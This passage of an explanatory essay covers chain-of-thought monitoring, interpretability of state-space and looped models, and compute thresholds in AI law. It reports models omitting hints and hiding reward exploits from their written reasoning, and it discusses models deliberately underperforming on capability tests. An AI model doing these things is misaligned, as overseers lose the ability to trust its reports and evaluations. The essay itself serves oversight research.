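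In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their written reasoning and got worse at it with more training after pretraining, which was encouraging for oversight. But in Astra, control over written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and Korbak was still looking for the cause in September. So a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next, even when their designs are similar.

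### How much the written record is worth

A model's written reasoning is already an incomplete account of how it reaches its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Models could answer most of these questions without much writing. Korbak and colleagues' argument offers no guarantee for such tasks, and they warned that harmless-looking reasoning on them is not strong evidence of safety.

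Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning, the share of scoring exploits that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. A developer can therefore damage visible reasoning by accident without changing the architecture.

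Some people at OpenAI conclude that safety should not depend on readable reasoning. Joshua Achiam wrote that it was always too fragile to be a long-term backstop. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it's still useful and has no replacement. Marcus agreed with Achiam about the fragility, but thought it would be insane to kick away the "rickety scaffolding" before there was something better. Shavit and Marcus have the stronger argument for the next few years, since the reasoning helped investigators in July despite its gaps.

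Further training may also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is highly informative about its eventual output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning became more useful in all three. But this only helps with what a model writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring both legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A looped model's written reasoning could be perfectly legible but leave out most of those steps.

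For models that reason in steps people can't read, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate those steps into readable text. It would be hard to know whether to trust the translation, because there would be no readable original to compare it with.

### Reading the numbers instead

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers directly. They developed most of their tools on transformers, but several also work on state-space models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested three tools on Mamba and on RWKV, another design with a fixed-size memory. They used the tools to steer a model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its internal state, to read off its provisional prediction at each layer, and to look for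 the right answer inside a model trained to give wrong ones. Most of the tools worked, and the researchers could improve some by using the model's memory.

Mamba seems to store facts in a similar way to transformers. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau searched for the parts of Mamba that recall facts by replacing internal numbers from one run with numbers from another and watching how the answer changed. As in transformers, parts of the middle layers mattered most at the last word of the subject's name. They could also insert a false fact by editing the parameters there.

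In a transformer, a researcher can look up the attention weight between two tokens, which gives at least a hint of how much one drew on the other. Mamba lacks this convenience, so researchers have to reconstruct something like an attention weight from its memory updates. Ameen Ali and colleagues showed how to do this in 2024.

Looped models have been harder to interpret. Wenquan Lu and colleagues examined one of them, Huginn, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). They gave it short arithmetic problems with an intermediate result and converted its internal numbers into word predictions after each layer. If Huginn were silently working step by step, the intermediate result should have appeared before the final answer, but they found little sign of this. What they could read also changed abruptly from one layer of the loop to the next and depended on the conversion method. Perhaps Huginn doesn't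 reason in steps that people would recognise, or perhaps the tools missed them. Either way, the tools worked least well on the type of model for which overseers would most need them, though Huginn is a single small model and wasn't very good at such problems.

Some new designs might be easier to inspect than a transformer. A pure state-space model stores everything it keeps from earlier text in a fixed-size memory, so there is less to search than in a transformer's cache, which grows with every token. Kosowski and his colleagues argue that the Dragon Hatchling is interpretable by design, because few of its units are active at once. They found individual connections that grew stronger when the text mentioned a particular concept, such as a currency. Other researchers have found units in transformers that also respond to single concepts, so it would be more useful to compare how much of each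 model's behaviour such units explain. Nobody has yet made that comparison at the size of a leading model.

### Laws that count operations

Current AI laws use training compute as a rough sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both thresholds include compute from later stages of training as well as pretraining.

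A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 in about 28 months. An architecture that cut it by a factor of 90, roughly the transformer's own gain at 2017 levels of compute, would bring about four and a half years of that progress at once.

Take a training run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations, the rough figure given earlier for Astra. That is 90 times the EU's threshold and 9 times California's. If the whole run were pretraining, a successor with a gain of 90 could reach the same loss with:

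(9 × 10²⁶) / 90 = 10²⁵ operations

A training run of 10²⁵ operations is exactly at the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. A well-funded start-up could afford to do the run on a thousand chips, which would take about four months if each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

The result changes if much of the compute goes into reinforcement learning, where nobody knows whether the gain would apply. Suppose pretraining takes 60% of the run and the new architecture makes only that part cheaper:

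(5.4 × 10²⁶) / 90 + 3.6 × 10²⁶ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The model would then still be above both thresholds. As developers shift compute towards reinforcement learning, a gain in pretraining alone does less to help them avoid these laws.

The leading companies would probably still be covered, because they would use the better architecture to train stronger models with just as much compute. The gap would be among smaller developers that could match last year's best model with less compute. Some of them would also be exempt from the heaviest duties in California's law, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

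Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. But no single threshold works for two architectures with very different efficiency. If the Commission divided its threshold by 90 to catch the new models, the limit would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. That limit would also cover Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary transformer that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and is far behind today's leading models.

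Regulators could judge a model by what it can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. That would work for any architecture, but only if models perform as well as they can in tests. A model that deliberately underperforms can look safer than it is, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to detect this. If the same new architecture also made that reasoning unreadable, regulators would have to rely more on capability tests while being less able to trust the results.
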